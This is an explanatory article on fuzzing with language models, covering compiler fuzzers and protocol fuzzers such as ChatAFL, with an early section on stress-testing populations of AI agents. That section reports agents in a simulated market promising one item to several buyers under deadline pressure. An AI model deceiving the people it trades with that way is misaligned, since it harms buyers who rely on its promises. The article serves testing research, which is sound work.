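# Language-model-guided fuzzing and what it teaches about stress-testing populations of AI agents

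## How a fuzzer works and where a language model enters

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, finds faults in software by running it on large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. The fuzzer is the program that generates the inputs, runs the software (the system under test) on them and records the failures. A campaign is one fuzzing run with a fixed budget of time, tests or money. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" from the expected one, so at least some of the inputs must be ones the developers did not plan for.

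Fuzzing began by accident on a stormy night in the autumn of 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a dial-up line, and noise on the line put garbage characters into his commands, which crashed text editors and other ordinary Unix programs. Miller turned this into a class project, and two students fed random characters to Unix utilities on several systems. Between 25% and 33% of the utilities crashed, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote. The results came out in 1990. Google now runs a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and since the end of 2022 some fuzzers have used language models to write or alter their inputs.

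### The loop

Miller's students generated each random input independently. Most fuzzers today keep the useful inputs and build on them. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michal Zalewski released in 2013 while at Google, made this approach popular. Other developers have since extended it as AFL++.

Before a campaign, the user compiles the system under test with a special compiler. It inserts small recording instructions, so that every run leaves a trace of the code it went through. The user also supplies one or more seeds, existing inputs from which the fuzzer makes new ones. The fuzzer then repeats six steps:

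1. It chooses a seed from the pool.
2. It changes the seed to get a new input. It may flip a few bits, add a small number to a byte, delete or copy a stretch, or join two inputs together. Each such change is a mutation.
3. It runs the system under test on the new input.
4. It measures coverage, the amount of the system's code that the tests have exercised.
5. It applies the oracle, the rule that decides whether the run was a failure, and stores any input that failed.
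6. It adds the input to the pool if the run did something new, and otherwise discards it.

AFL++ decides whether an input did "something new" by counting the jumps between basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) gives the example of a run that passes through blocks A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E. The fuzzer's table records A→B three times, B→C three times, C→A twice, and C→D and D→E once each. Two runs with the same table count as equivalent. The fuzzer adds an input to the pool if it causes a jump that no earlier run made, and may also add it if a jump happens a different number of times. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, only about 10–30% of a typical pool of 1,000 to 10,000 inputs was added because of a new jump.

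Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) follows one short input through this loop. The only seed was a text file containing the word "hello", and the system under test was djpeg, a small utility that decodes JPEG images. djpeg rejected the file because its first two bytes (68 and 65 in hexadecimal) were not those of a JPEG. One of AFL's early mutations set the first byte to ff. djpeg rejected that file too, and to a user the two refusals would have looked alike, but the trace showed a slightly different path through the code, so AFL kept the input as a new seed. AFL soon set the second byte to d8, and the error changed to a premature end of file, because djpeg was now treating the input as a truncated JPEG. AFL had no description of the format, but after several hundred million runs, which took about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced its first valid image, a blank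 grey picture 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

Guessing two particular bytes together takes 65,536 random tries on average. If coverage shows when the first byte is right, the fuzzer can guess them one at a time, which takes about 512. This doesn't work when coverage doesn't reveal partial progress. Zalewski's counterexample is a program that compares a 14-character password in a single step. A nearly right guess leaves the same trace as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer must search about 5 × 10³³ possibilities.

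The oracle is very crude, because it counts a run as a failure only if the program crashes or hangs. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter points out that a Java compiler could print the Gettysburg Address in Latin and still pass. Differential testing is a stricter oracle for compilers. The tester compiles one program with two compilers, runs both results and treats different outputs as a sign of a bug. Detecting more kinds of failure requires more knowledge of correct behaviour.

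A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use. It has no input of its own, so to fuzz one, the tester also writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions. If the harness calls the functions in a forbidden order, it will produce crashes caused by the tester's mistake rather than a bug in the library.

### Kinds of fuzzer

AFL mutates existing inputs. Other fuzzers generate each input from scratch. The best-known of these is Csmith, a 2011 tool that writes random C programs to test compilers. Its rules exclude anything that the C language leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct result. AFL and Csmith are classical fuzzers, meaning they use no language model.

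Fuzzers also differ in how much of the system under test they can observe. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's or Csmith, gets only the outputs. A grey-box fuzzer gets partial information from inside each run, usually coverage, so people often call it coverage-guided. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic. It collects the conditions that a run met at each branch and computes an input that would take a different branch, which in principle gets it past the password check that stops AFL. This analysis is slow, though, and according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison account, no fuzzer in common use depends on it.

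### Why random changes fail on structured inputs

A compiler splits the text into words, checks the grammar, checks that the types fit, and only then optimises the program and produces machine code. Flipping the lowest bit of the first letter in "int x = 5;" changes "int" to "hnt". The compiler finds no such type and stops before it reaches the optimiser, which contains a large part of a compiler's difficult code.

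Even-Mendoza, Sharma and colleagues compared eight fuzzers in their 2023 paper on *GrayC*, a grey-box fuzzer for C compilers. They ran each fuzzer ten times, for 24 hours each time, and recorded the validity rate, the share of generated programs that a standard compiler accepted. The rate was 1.55% for a fuzzer that changes bytes, counting only the programs it saved for adding coverage, and 99.96% for Csmith. GrayC reached 99.47% with mutations that act on the parsed program instead of its bytes, such as duplicating a statement or replacing an expression with a constant of the same type.

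However, generating valid programs is not enough to keep finding bugs. The same researchers ran Csmith for six months on recent versions of two major compilers, GCC and Clang, and found no bugs. GrayC, which they ran on a wider range of versions, found 15 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang. Their preferred explanation is that compilers become immune to a black-box fuzzer once developers have fixed the bugs that its kind of program can trigger.

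Useful inputs are both valid and unusual, which makes them hard to produce by chance. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gives an example from a compiler for ChocoPy, a small teaching version of Python. Part of its type checker runs only if the program defines a class that overrides an inherited method. A generator that follows the grammar and chooses at random will almost never write such a program. A person can write a generator that produces such programs deliberately, but this takes a lot of work and the generator fits only one target.

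### The jobs a language model can do

A language model trained on large amounts of code has met inheritance and method overriding many times over, and can write a program that contains them on request. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques*, count TitanFuzz as the first fuzzer to exploit this for deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch. It appeared as a preprint at the end of 2022 and at a conference in 2023. Since then researchers have tried models in nearly every part of the loop:

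- A model can write inputs, as in TitanFuzz, where it produces short programs that call the library's functions.
- It can alter existing inputs, for instance by filling gaps that the fuzzer has cut into a seed.
- It can write mutators, pieces of code that each carry out one kind of mutation, or a whole generator in the manner of Csmith.
- It can write harnesses, a job in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled 64% of one set of cases without human help, according to Huang and colleagues.
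- It can read a specification and extract the rules for a well-formed input, as it does for network protocols in ChatAFL.
- It can choose the next message in an exchange when the fuzzer has stopped making progress, which ChatAFL also has it do.
- It can judge the outcome, as in *FLARE* (2026), where one model searches the logs of a multi-agent system for violations and a second checks its findings.

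The division of labour matters because of throughput, the number of tests that a fuzzer generates and runs in a given time. AFL took several hundred million runs to produce its JPEG, and that many calls to a large model would be too expensive. One way to reduce the expense is to split the work between models. Fuzz4All, a fuzzer for compilers and other language tools, uses a large model to condense the documentation and a small one to write programs in bulk. The other way is to have the model write code that makes the inputs. InputBlaster, which tests mobile apps, works this way because asking the model for every text input was too slow and expensive.

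Vikram took the second route furthest by giving a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) the source code of seven Java programs and libraries and having it write a generator for each. These generators reached higher coverage than human-written ones on six of the seven, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Adding coverage-guided mutation typically gained less than 3%. If that result holds on other targets, a good generator can replace much of the feedback loop that made AFL successful. However, *Towards Reliable LLM-Driven Fuzz Testing* (2025) treats reliability as a central problem for the field, because many model-generated harnesses and seeds fail basic validity checks.

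### From programs to groups of agents

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps with tools, memory or messages to others. An agent population is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts 100 agents in a second-hand market. Each has a persona, a stock of goods taken from eBay listings, something to buy and a minimum selling price. The agents search, post listings, haggle, accept offers and rate one another. As in many real second-hand markets, accepting an offer does not reserve the item, so a seller can promise one phone to two buyers.

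The researchers ran the market for 30 simulated days and then copied its entire state. In each copy, 20 of the agents continued for another week under one of three sets of instructions, while the other 80 continued as before. One set added transaction targets and deadlines. This is a perturbation, a deliberate change to a population's members, messages, rules or surroundings to see whether the population fails. Under deadline pressure, the number of agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and all five models tested tried more often to promise the same item to several buyers.

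The parallel with fuzzing is fairly close. The saved market corresponds to the seed, and the added instruction to the mutation. The oracle combines ownership records, which show whether a seller had the goods, with a language model that judges messages against a written rubric. The failures don't cause crashes, though. The platform can record a sale as complete when the seller never had the item, and only a check against the ownership records reveals the failure.

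Some failures can't be traced to a single agent. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which five firms run by language models sell the same product, and each may undercut the others until all of them are selling at a loss. When the researchers told three of the five to keep prices above cost, 20% of the firms running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt if each buyer saw one firm's price, and more than 80% did if each buyer saw three. Changing that one number in the market's rules looks harmless, even helpful to customers, and a tester who examined the agents one at a time would have had little reason to try it.

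People picked the changes in both experiments. A fuzzer for agent populations would have to find them itself. The case for using a language model is the same as with compilers, because random changes to a market would mostly be meaningless, and the informative ones are both plausible and unexpected. If models help make hard inputs for programs, they might also help make hard situations for agents. One reason for caution is the number of model calls needed. The published records of BazaarBench cover 357,608 model calls across three base markets and 45 continuations, so each run of a market takes thousands of calls, whereas AFL could do several hundred million runs to arrive at a blank picture.

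## Experiments on compilers

Csmith has more than 80,000 lines of code and covers C and part of C++. Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) tested Fuzz4All on six languages. Its main components take only 872 lines because its language model was already trained on code in those languages.

### A model that writes the test programs

In Fuzz4All, the user supplies a manual, a specification or some example code, and GPT-4 writes four different summaries of it. For std::expected, a feature added to C++ in 2023, the summary cut the reference page from 498 words to 214, partly by grouping functions that the page described one at a time in nearly the same words. StarCoder, a smaller model trained on code in more than 80 languages, writes the test programs.

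Fuzz4All then has StarCoder write 30 programs from each of the four summaries and picks the summary that yields the most distinct programs that the compiler accepts. This takes a little over two minutes on average.

In the main loop, each prompt to StarCoder combines the winning summary, one earlier program, and an instruction. Fuzz4All picks the earlier program at random from those in the previous batch that the system under test accepted. It also picks at random whether the instruction asks for a new program, a changed version of the earlier one, or a program with the same meaning. Xia and colleagues give an example with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. StarCoder first wrote a formula, then changed the type of one variable and added a computation, and then, when asked for an equivalent, added only a syntax tag. That last formula crashed the solver,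 and the developers confirmed and fixed the bug. Unlike AFL, which keeps an input because it reached new code, Fuzz4All does not use coverage in this loop.

Xia and colleagues ran Fuzz4All on nine systems: GCC and Clang for both C and C++, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC5, the Go toolchain, the Java compiler javac, and Qiskit, a Python framework for quantum computing. To compare coverage with classical fuzzers, most built for the language being tested, they chose one system per language, ran every fuzzer for 24 hours and repeated each run five times. The table gives the best classical fuzzer for each system.

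| System | Best rival | Programs: rival / Fuzz4All | Valid: rival / Fuzz4All | Gain in lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (C) | GrayC | 104,326 / 44,324 | 96% / 37% | 18.8% |
| GCC (C++) | YARPGen | 255,581 / 26,365 | 100% / 41% | 26.5% |
| CVC5 | TypeFuzz | 43,001 / 36,054 | 93% / 48% | 24.9% |
| Go | go-fuzz | 20,002 / 22,817 | 100% / 23% | 13.7% |
| javac | Hephaestus | 728,217 / 31,967 | 57% / 49% | 60.9% |
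| Qiskit | MorphQ | 38,474 / 33,454 | 100% / 25% | 75.6% |

Fuzz4All covered more lines on all six, by 36.8% on average, and each difference was statistically significant. On GCC it did so with about 16,500 valid C programs, compared with GrayC's 100,000. GrayC led in the first hours because it starts from good seeds, but its coverage flattened out, while Fuzz4All was still reaching new code when the day-long run ended.

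Fuzz4All reports a smaller experiment, with 10,000 programs per run, that removes parts of the system to measure what each contributes. StarCoder's C programs covered about 127,000 lines of GCC with no documentation in the prompt, 137,000 with the raw documentation and 183,000 with GPT-4's summary. With the summary but no earlier program in the prompt, coverage fell to 143,000 lines. The summary helped much less on other languages, adding under 3% on Go.

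Documentation also lets the user aim the fuzzer. When the prompt described only std::expected, about 80% of the programs used that feature, compared with 1.3% in a general run. The aimed run covered less of the compiler overall. Aiming is most useful for features too new to be common in the model's training data. The general run on Qiskit never used any of three recent features, but aimed runs used them in 55% to 76% of programs.

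Fuzz4All found 98 bugs across the nine systems. Developers confirmed 64 as new, already knew of 26, declined to fix 2 and had not yet decided on the other 6. One bug came from a Qiskit program in which StarCoder named a register "crz", which is also the name of an operation in the file format that Qiskit exports to. The exporter wrote an ambiguous file without raising an error, and Qiskit crashed when it read the file back. An earlier Qiskit fuzzer could not have found this bug, because its templates never name registers. The bug total is weaker evidence than the coverage table for comparing fuzzers, because Xia and colleagues did not run a matching bug hunt with the rival fuzzers.

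### Better search with newer models

In *FUNFUZZ*, Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos (2026) reran Fuzz4All with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a newer code model than GPT-4 and StarCoder, which both date from 2023. They compared it with their own fuzzer, FunFuzz, running on the same model. FunFuzz keeps the summarising step and brings back coverage feedback. It runs five separate searches ("islands"), each starting from an instruction about a different topic in the documentation. A program's score depends on how many lines of the compiler it reaches that its island had not reached before, and high scorers are more likely to appear in the island's next prompt. Every three hours, the weaker islands drop the lowest-scoring 30% of their programs and take in some of the best from the stronger islands.

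With about 238,000 C programs each, FunFuzz covered 12.1% more lines of GCC than Fuzz4All and 5.8% more of Clang. On C++ the gains were 14.1% and 1.5%. The gain on GCC's C++ compiler rose to 31% when both fuzzers had 24 hours, but FunFuzz produced more than twice as many programs, which accounts for much of the increase. On C, running five copies of Fuzz4All in parallel was worse than running one, which Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute to the copies' overlapping exploration. In all, FunFuzz found 119 distinct failures in GCC and Clang, of which developers had confirmed 80.

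The same experiment included Kitten, a classical fuzzer that mutates a curated collection of seed programs. It ran 857,567 C programs in 24 hours, of which only 17% were valid, and covered more of both compilers than Fuzz4All did. FunFuzz's coverage was 4% higher than Kitten's on GCC and 2% higher on Clang. It found more distinct crashes than Kitten on GCC (14 to 9) but fewer on Clang (24 to 26). When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave FunFuzz seeds from the same source as Kitten's, it found 34 crashes on GCC and 52 on Clang. Good seeds therefore helped at least as much as the model, and combining the two worked best.

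WhiteFox, a fuzzer for deep-learning compilers, gives a language model the compiler's source code. According to *The Mutators Reloaded* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model reads the source and derives requirements for test programs, and then a model writes programs that meet them. This should help with testing optimisations, since a language manual explains which programs are legal but not which ones will trigger a particular optimisation.

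### A model that writes the tool

Fuzz4All, FunFuzz and WhiteFox call a model for every new test program. Ou and colleagues avoided this with MetaMut, which uses GPT-4 to write mutators. Once the mutators exist, the fuzzer runs them as ordinary code, without calling the model again.

MetaMut first asks GPT-4 to invent a mutator by combining an action, such as "swap" or "inline", with a part of a program, such as an if statement or an array dimension. One of GPT-4's ideas was to change a function's return type to void, remove its return statements and replace every use of its result with a default value. GPT-4 then fills in a code template that carries out the idea. Finally, MetaMut runs the mutator on small test programs that GPT-4 also wrote and checks, in this order, that the mutator:

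1. compiles,
2. finishes without hanging,
3. doesn't crash,
4. produces output,
5. changes the program, and
6. leaves a program that still compiles.

If a check fails, GPT-4 gets the error and tries again. Its first version of the return-type mutator did not update the places that call the function, so a line such as "int x = foo();" no longer compiled. GPT-4 fixed this after two rounds of feedback. The fuzzer then applied the mutator to a program from GCC's test suite and exposed a previously unknown bug in Clang.

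GPT-4 produced 68 mutators while a researcher spent about two weeks correcting them and improving the prompts. It produced another 50 in 100 automatic runs, though 24 of those runs failed for technical reasons such as timeouts. The model calls cost about $0.50 per mutator, or roughly $60 for all 118. Ou and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4 write the test programs directly would have cost about $1 million at the scale of their bug hunt.

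The main experiment compared four classical fuzzers with a simple coverage-guided fuzzer that used the mutators. Each fuzzer ran for 24 hours on recent versions of GCC and Clang, with 60 copies in parallel on each compiler. The automatic mutators alone covered 5.4% more of GCC and 6.1% more of Clang than the best classical fuzzer. They found 59 distinct crashes and the hand-corrected set found 90, compared with 19 for AFL++, 13 for GrayC, 2 for YARPGen and none for Csmith. Over eight months, a more heavily engineered version found 131 bugs, of which developers confirmed 129.

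MetaMut's fuzzer is also much faster. It made about 11 programs a second, while Fuzz4All made 44,324 C programs in a day, or about one every two seconds. The hardware differed, so the comparison is rough, but a fuzzer that has to wait for a model to write several hundred words will always be slower than one that edits a parsed program.

*Mut4All* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the model better source material, 1,000 old bug reports, half about Rust and half about C++. For each report, GPT-4o identified the language feature that had caused the bug and designed a mutator around it. One report described how Clang crashed on a class with a member of its own type, which C++ forbids. GPT-4o wrote a mutator that inserts such a member into any class, and its output crashed GCC, a different compiler. The process produced 722 working mutators at about $0.08 each without the two weeks of hand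 correction, although the researchers did write 20 example mutators to fine-tune the model.

The Mut4All fuzzer found 96 bugs, 58 of which developers confirmed as new. In a manual check of a sample, only 44% of the working Rust mutators and 37% of the C++ ones matched their descriptions exactly. The share was about 65% among mutators that had exposed confirmed bugs. Correct code evidently helps, but an incorrect mutator can still produce a useful test, so errors matter less in mutators than in most software.

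*ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) presents ELFuzz, which has a model write whole input generators in Python. ELFuzz starts with a program that prints random text. In each of 50 rounds, CodeLlama, a fairly small open model, produces 200 new generators by joining two existing ones, rewriting some lines in the middle of one, or finishing one that has been cut short. ELFuzz runs each generator briefly and keeps ten for the next round.

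ELFuzz looks for the ten generators that together cover the most lines, rather than the ten with the highest individual coverage. It may therefore keep a generator that reaches only 6 lines alongside one that reaches 11, if some of those 6 are lines that the other misses. Replacing this rule with a plain ranking reduced the coverage of the finished generators by between 7% and 62%.

Chen and colleagues tested ELFuzz on seven programs, including the Python interpreter, the database SQLite and the solver cvc5, but no C compiler. They ran each finished generator for ten minutes, then used its outputs as seeds for 24 hours of fuzzing with AFL++. The generators reached up to 418.5% more coverage than those of rival methods, none of which used a language model, and helped find up to 216.7% more planted bugs. The advantage disappeared over the 24 hours on JSON and regular expressions, whose formats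 are simple enough for mutation to handle well. A two-week campaign on cvc5 found five bugs, three of them exploitable.

These comparisons leave out the time needed to evolve a generator, which was between 20 and 55 hours. On the XML library libxml2, ELFuzz's seeds took 30 minutes to expose three quarters of the bugs they would find in a day, and the next-best method took 78 minutes to find as many, but ELFuzz had already spent over 25 hours evolving the generator. Evolving a generator is therefore worthwhile only if it is reused or its inputs reach bugs that the other methods would miss.

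A tool that the model writes once also can't adapt during the campaign. ELFuzz missed some planted bugs because its generators never produced the features those bugs depended on, such as Python's match statement. MetaMut's mutators missed 17 crashes that classical fuzzers found, partly because some of GrayC's mutators do things outside the pattern that MetaMut's prompt describes. In 2024 Ou and colleagues thought the models of the time couldn't write a mutator without a template and a library of helper functions. The coding agents in Vikram's 2026 experiment wrote entire generators after reading the target's source code, so models may now need less of that support.

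### The two designs on the same compilers

An experiment in *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included both designs. The paper's own fuzzer, also called FeatureFuzz, has a model write every program, but bases the programs on old bugs. A model read 18,158 past GCC bugs and described the conditions that triggered them, such as "an index variable whose value exceeds the array bounds", each with a short piece of code. This produced a pool of 74,362 conditions. For each new test, FeatureFuzz draws two conditions from the pool, a small model adds others that would connect them, and a larger model writes one program that meets them all. If the program reaches new compiler code, FeatureFuzz queues the added conditions for later use.

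Some compiler bugs appear only when a program meets several conditions at once. One crash in GCC 15 required an array access inside an if condition, an index past the end of that array, a jump to the address of a function, and the placement of that jump in a branch of the if statement. A mutator that adds one of these to a program tends to break another.

He and colleagues ran seven fuzzers on GCC and Clang for 24 hours, five times each. Fuzz4All and FeatureFuzz both used Qwen3-32B. They also tested a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned directly on the programs from old bug reports. LegoFuzz, which builds programs from existing functions, found no crashes, and neither did YARPGen.

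| Fuzzer | Valid programs | Lines of GCC covered | Distinct crashes, GCC and Clang |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureFuzz | 40% | 420,239 | 167 |
| MetaMut | 85% | 331,381 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned model | 73% | 325,110 | 48 |
| Mut4All | 48% | 286,987 | 11 |
| Fuzz4All | 36% | 183,780 | 12 |
| YARPGen | 79% | 146,800 | 0 |
| LegoFuzz | 99% | 134,825 | 0 |

MetaMut, which uses mutators written by a language model, easily beat Fuzz4All, which has a model write the test programs, even though Fuzz4All used a newer model. FeatureFuzz beat both. It made about 50,000 programs in a day, against roughly 350,000 for the mutation fuzzers, but 19% of its programs reached new code in GCC, against about 3% of theirs. Its calls to Qwen3-32B cost about $0.15 per thousand programs, or about $7 a day. Ou and colleagues' estimate of $1 million was for a much larger campaign at GPT-4's prices, so the loss of speed is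 now a stronger objection to keeping a model in the loop than the expense.

The rankings differ between these papers, however. Wang and colleagues ran Mut4All and MetaMut with the same underlying model and found that Mut4All had higher coverage on both GCC and Clang. In the FeatureFuzz experiment, MetaMut was clearly ahead of Mut4All. The set-ups differed, for instance in the seeds. Wang and colleagues had enlarged Mut4All's seed set to 68,176 C++ programs, while He and colleagues started both tools from GCC's test suite. In each case the researchers' own fuzzer came first. Both teams found that fuzzers that use a model, in either design, reach more of a compiler than generators such as YARPGen.

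### Why fewer valid programs can cover more code

Fuzz4All and FeatureFuzz cover the most code even though most of their programs don't compile, partly because rejecting a program also takes code. A compiler's front end, which checks grammar and types, contains a lot of code for diagnosing mistakes, and a fuzzer that generates only correct programs never runs it. In Ou and colleagues' experiment, only 3.5% of AFL++'s programs compiled, compared with 99.9% of Csmith's, yet AFL++ covered more of both compilers.

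A generator can easily reach a high validity rate by writing simple programs. When Xia and colleagues ran Fuzz4All without documentation, StarCoder's programs were valid more often but covered less code in all six languages. Csmith similarly keeps its programs valid by leaving out parts of the language that are hard to use safely.

FeatureFuzz provides the clearest test, because He and colleagues varied how many conditions from old bugs went into each program. With one condition per program, 74% of the programs were valid and the fuzzer found 51 crashes. With full groups of conditions, validity fell to 40% and crashes rose to 129. With random groups that no model had made coherent, only 24% of the programs were valid, but the fuzzer still found 127 crashes. Demanding combinations are harder to write correctly, and compilers also handle them badly.

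Validity still matters for testing the optimiser and the back end (the stage that produces machine code), because the compiler rejects invalid programs before they reach either stage. AFL++ found no crashes in either, and 11 of its 15 crashes in GCC were in the front end. MetaMut's hand-corrected mutators, with 74% of their programs valid, found 35 crashes in the optimisers and back ends. The right validity rate depends on which part of the compiler the tester wants to test. FeatureFuzz reached GCC's back end with 40% of its programs valid, so a fuzzer needs enough valid programs to test that stage, but most of its programs don't have to be valid.

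### What coverage and crash counts leave out

Coverage predicts bugs only loosely, because a line of code counts as covered after a single execution, whatever data it handled. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, GrayC covered more of GCC than AFL++ did but found 2 crashes, while AFL++ found 15.

A GCC bug found by MetaMut shows the difference. The bug was in the vectoriser, which makes a loop process several values at a time. MetaMut took a program with a loop that counts down from a number n and applied three mutators. One moved n from the function's parameters into its body and set it to zero, which let the compiler work out the loop's behaviour in advance. The other two simplified an array so that the vectoriser would try to optimise the loop. The loop then counted down from zero towards minus infinity, the vectoriser miscalculated the number of repetitions, and GCC hung. An ordinary loop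 would have covered much of the same code without causing a hang.

A larger gap in counting crashes is that it misses miscompilations, in which a compiler accepts a correct program, finishes normally and produces machine code that gives the wrong answer. These are arguably the worst compiler bugs, because the programmer gets no warning. All 131 of MetaMut's bugs were crashes, failed internal checks or hangs. FeatureFuzz's oracle also looks for crashes, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues state that FunFuzz's oracle does not cover miscompilations. Fuzz4All also relied mostly on crashes, although users can add other oracles.

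Differential testing can detect miscompilations, but only on programs that have a single correct result, which Csmith guarantees but a language model does not. FeatureFuzz deliberately writes programs that read past the end of an array, for which C allows any result, so a disagreement between two compilers on such a program doesn't show a miscompilation. Mut4All does compare compilers, and its developers then checked the recorded programs by hand for this problem. Letting a model write programs more freely helps it reach new compiler code but makes differential testing, the stricter oracle, harder to use.

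Crash counts can also undervalue classical tools. YARPGen and LegoFuzz found no crashes in the FeatureFuzz experiment, but He and colleagues point out that these tools are meant to exercise aggressive optimisations, not to cause crashes in general. The counts excluded any wrong-code bugs the tools might have exposed.

### Whether the bugs matter in practice

A bug found by a fuzzer may be triggered only by programs that no person would write. A direct test would be to compile a large body of existing software with both the faulty compiler and a repaired one, then compare the results. The experiments on these fuzzers offer less direct evidence.

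Developers take many of the reports seriously. GCC's developers confirmed 48 MetaMut bugs and gave 19 of them a priority of P2 or higher, including three at P1. Nineteen of the 48 affected more than one major version. However, confirmation means only that the developers could reproduce the failure, and only 35 of MetaMut's 129 confirmed bugs had been fixed when Ou and colleagues published. Clang had over 20,000 open issues at the time, so a slow repair needn't mean that the bug is trivial.

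Some of the bugs have clearly affected few people. One of Mut4All's mutators passed 1,024 to a built-in size check that normally takes a value from 0 to 3, and Clang crashed. The bug had been there since version 9, for almost six years. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of how deep their fuzzer reaches. It also means that, despite Clang's heavy use over that time, apparently nobody had needed to write that line or had bothered to report the crash.

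The share of bugs that correct programs can trigger is a better guide than crash totals to what programmers would meet. In a three-day campaign FeatureFuzz found 122 bugs, 48 of them from programs that compile. About 92% of the old GCC crashes that He and colleagues drew on came from valid programs, compared with about 22% of FeatureFuzz's crashes in the controlled experiments. Testers file bug reports as well as ordinary users, so the 92% doesn't purely reflect everyday use, but the gap suggests that crash totals from fuzzers overstate what programmers would meet. A crash on an invalid program usually does its author little harm, since the compiler should have rejected the program anyway, although the author loses the error message that would have explained why.

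Which build of the compiler fails also matters. Developers test with internal checks (assertions) switched on, which stop the compiler as soon as something looks inconsistent. Of MetaMut's 131 bugs, 111 were failed assertions. For FeatureFuzz, He and colleagues reported that 58 of the 122 bugs appeared only in builds with these checks, while 64 also affected the release builds that users install. Nine of the 64 corrupted the compiler's memory.

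Those nine matter even if ordinary programs never trigger them, because someone could deliberately write a program that does. Many projects automatically compile code that strangers propose, on machines that may hold passwords and the keys for publishing new releases. He and colleagues argue that an attacker could take over such a machine by submitting a program that exploits a memory bug in the compiler, but they don't demonstrate such an attack. One of their examples uses nothing exotic, though. It is a short C++ class that holds a shared pointer to a string and can convert itself to that string. While compiling it, Clang wrote 24 bytes past the end of a block of memory.

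## Experiments on network protocols and other programs that keep state

Unlike a compiler, which starts afresh with each program it reads, a server keeps information from one message to the next, so a request that works now may fail a minute later. Such programs are called stateful, and their state is the stored information that affects how they treat the next input. Many of their bugs appear only after certain messages arrive in a certain order, so a fuzzer has to produce whole sequences of messages to find them.

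The Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), which lets a media player control a stream on a server, shows why programs that keep state are hard to fuzz. Its specification describes four states: INIT, READY, PLAY and RECORD. A SETUP request moves the server from INIT to READY. PLAY starts the stream, PAUSE returns the server to READY, and TEARDOWN ends the session. If PLAY arrives before SETUP, the server rejects it. The server also assigns each session an identifier when it answers SETUP, and later requests must include it, so a valid sequence of requests depends partly on the server's replies.

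### AFLNet and response codes

Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, adapted AFL to servers by using a recorded conversation between a client and a server as the seed. The fuzzer, AFLNet, takes the client's part. It has no specification to work from, so it infers the server's state from the response code, the number that many servers put at the start of a reply, such as 200 for success. Each round of its loop has five steps:

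1. AFLNet chooses a state to test, favouring states that it has rarely reached or that have led to new coverage before.
2. It picks a saved conversation that passes through that state and cuts it into the messages that lead there, the messages to change, and whatever follows.
3. It mutates the middle part, either byte by byte as AFL does or by inserting, deleting, repeating or replacing whole messages.
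4. It sends the whole conversation to a freshly started server and records the response codes.
5. It saves the conversation if it ran new code, reached a new state or caused a new transition, meaning a move from one state to another.

AFLNet is slow because it has to start the server, wait between messages and shut everything down for every test. The user also has to write clean-up scripts, because files left over from one run can affect the next (Andronidis and Cadar, 2022, *SnapFuzz*). *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured AFLNet on 13 servers at between 0.7 and 14.5 conversations a second, whereas AFL ran thousands of inputs a second before it produced its blank JPEG. Waiting a second or two for a language model therefore slows testing proportionally less with a server than with an image decoder.

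### ChatAFL's three uses of a model

AFLNet depends heavily on its seeds. The standard seeds for Live555, a widely used RTSP server, contain only four of the protocol's ten request types, and PAUSE is not one of them. Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, searched the conversations AFLNet had saved and found none of the six missing types. They built ChatAFL by adding the language model GPT-3.5 to AFLNet at three points, and tested each use on RTSP before running the full trial.

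ChatAFL first prompts the model for a grammar of each request type, giving it the protocol's name and two examples of the format. Each grammar fixes the keywords and marks the values that the fuzzer may change. For PLAY, these include the session identifier and the time range. ChatAFL repeats the prompt five times, keeps the majority answer, and then mutates values throughout the campaign without prompting for the grammars again. It still makes some of AFL's random changes, to reach corner cases that well-formed messages would miss.

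To check the grammars, two of the researchers spent eight hours extracting the correct ones from the 92-page specification. They compared these with 50 answers from the model. For nine of the ten request types, every grammar the model gave was correct. For PLAY, it left out the optional time range in 15 of the 50 answers.

ChatAFL then asks the model to add the missing request types, two at a time, to the recorded conversations it uses as seeds. In a test with 100 requests, the model put 99 in a suitable place. Live555 accepted 55% of them unchanged. It rejected 20% because it doesn't support those requests, and the rest because they had the wrong session identifier. The model had no way of knowing the right one, and the server accepted all of those requests once the researchers corrected it.

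ChatAFL's third use of the model comes during the campaign. After 512 conversations in a row without new coverage, which takes about ten minutes, it gives the model the exchange so far and asks for a request that would change the server's state. The researchers tried this prompt 100 times for each of the four RTSP states. Between 69% and 89% of the proposed requests would have changed the state, depending on the starting state. Most of the others were legitimate requests that left the state unchanged.

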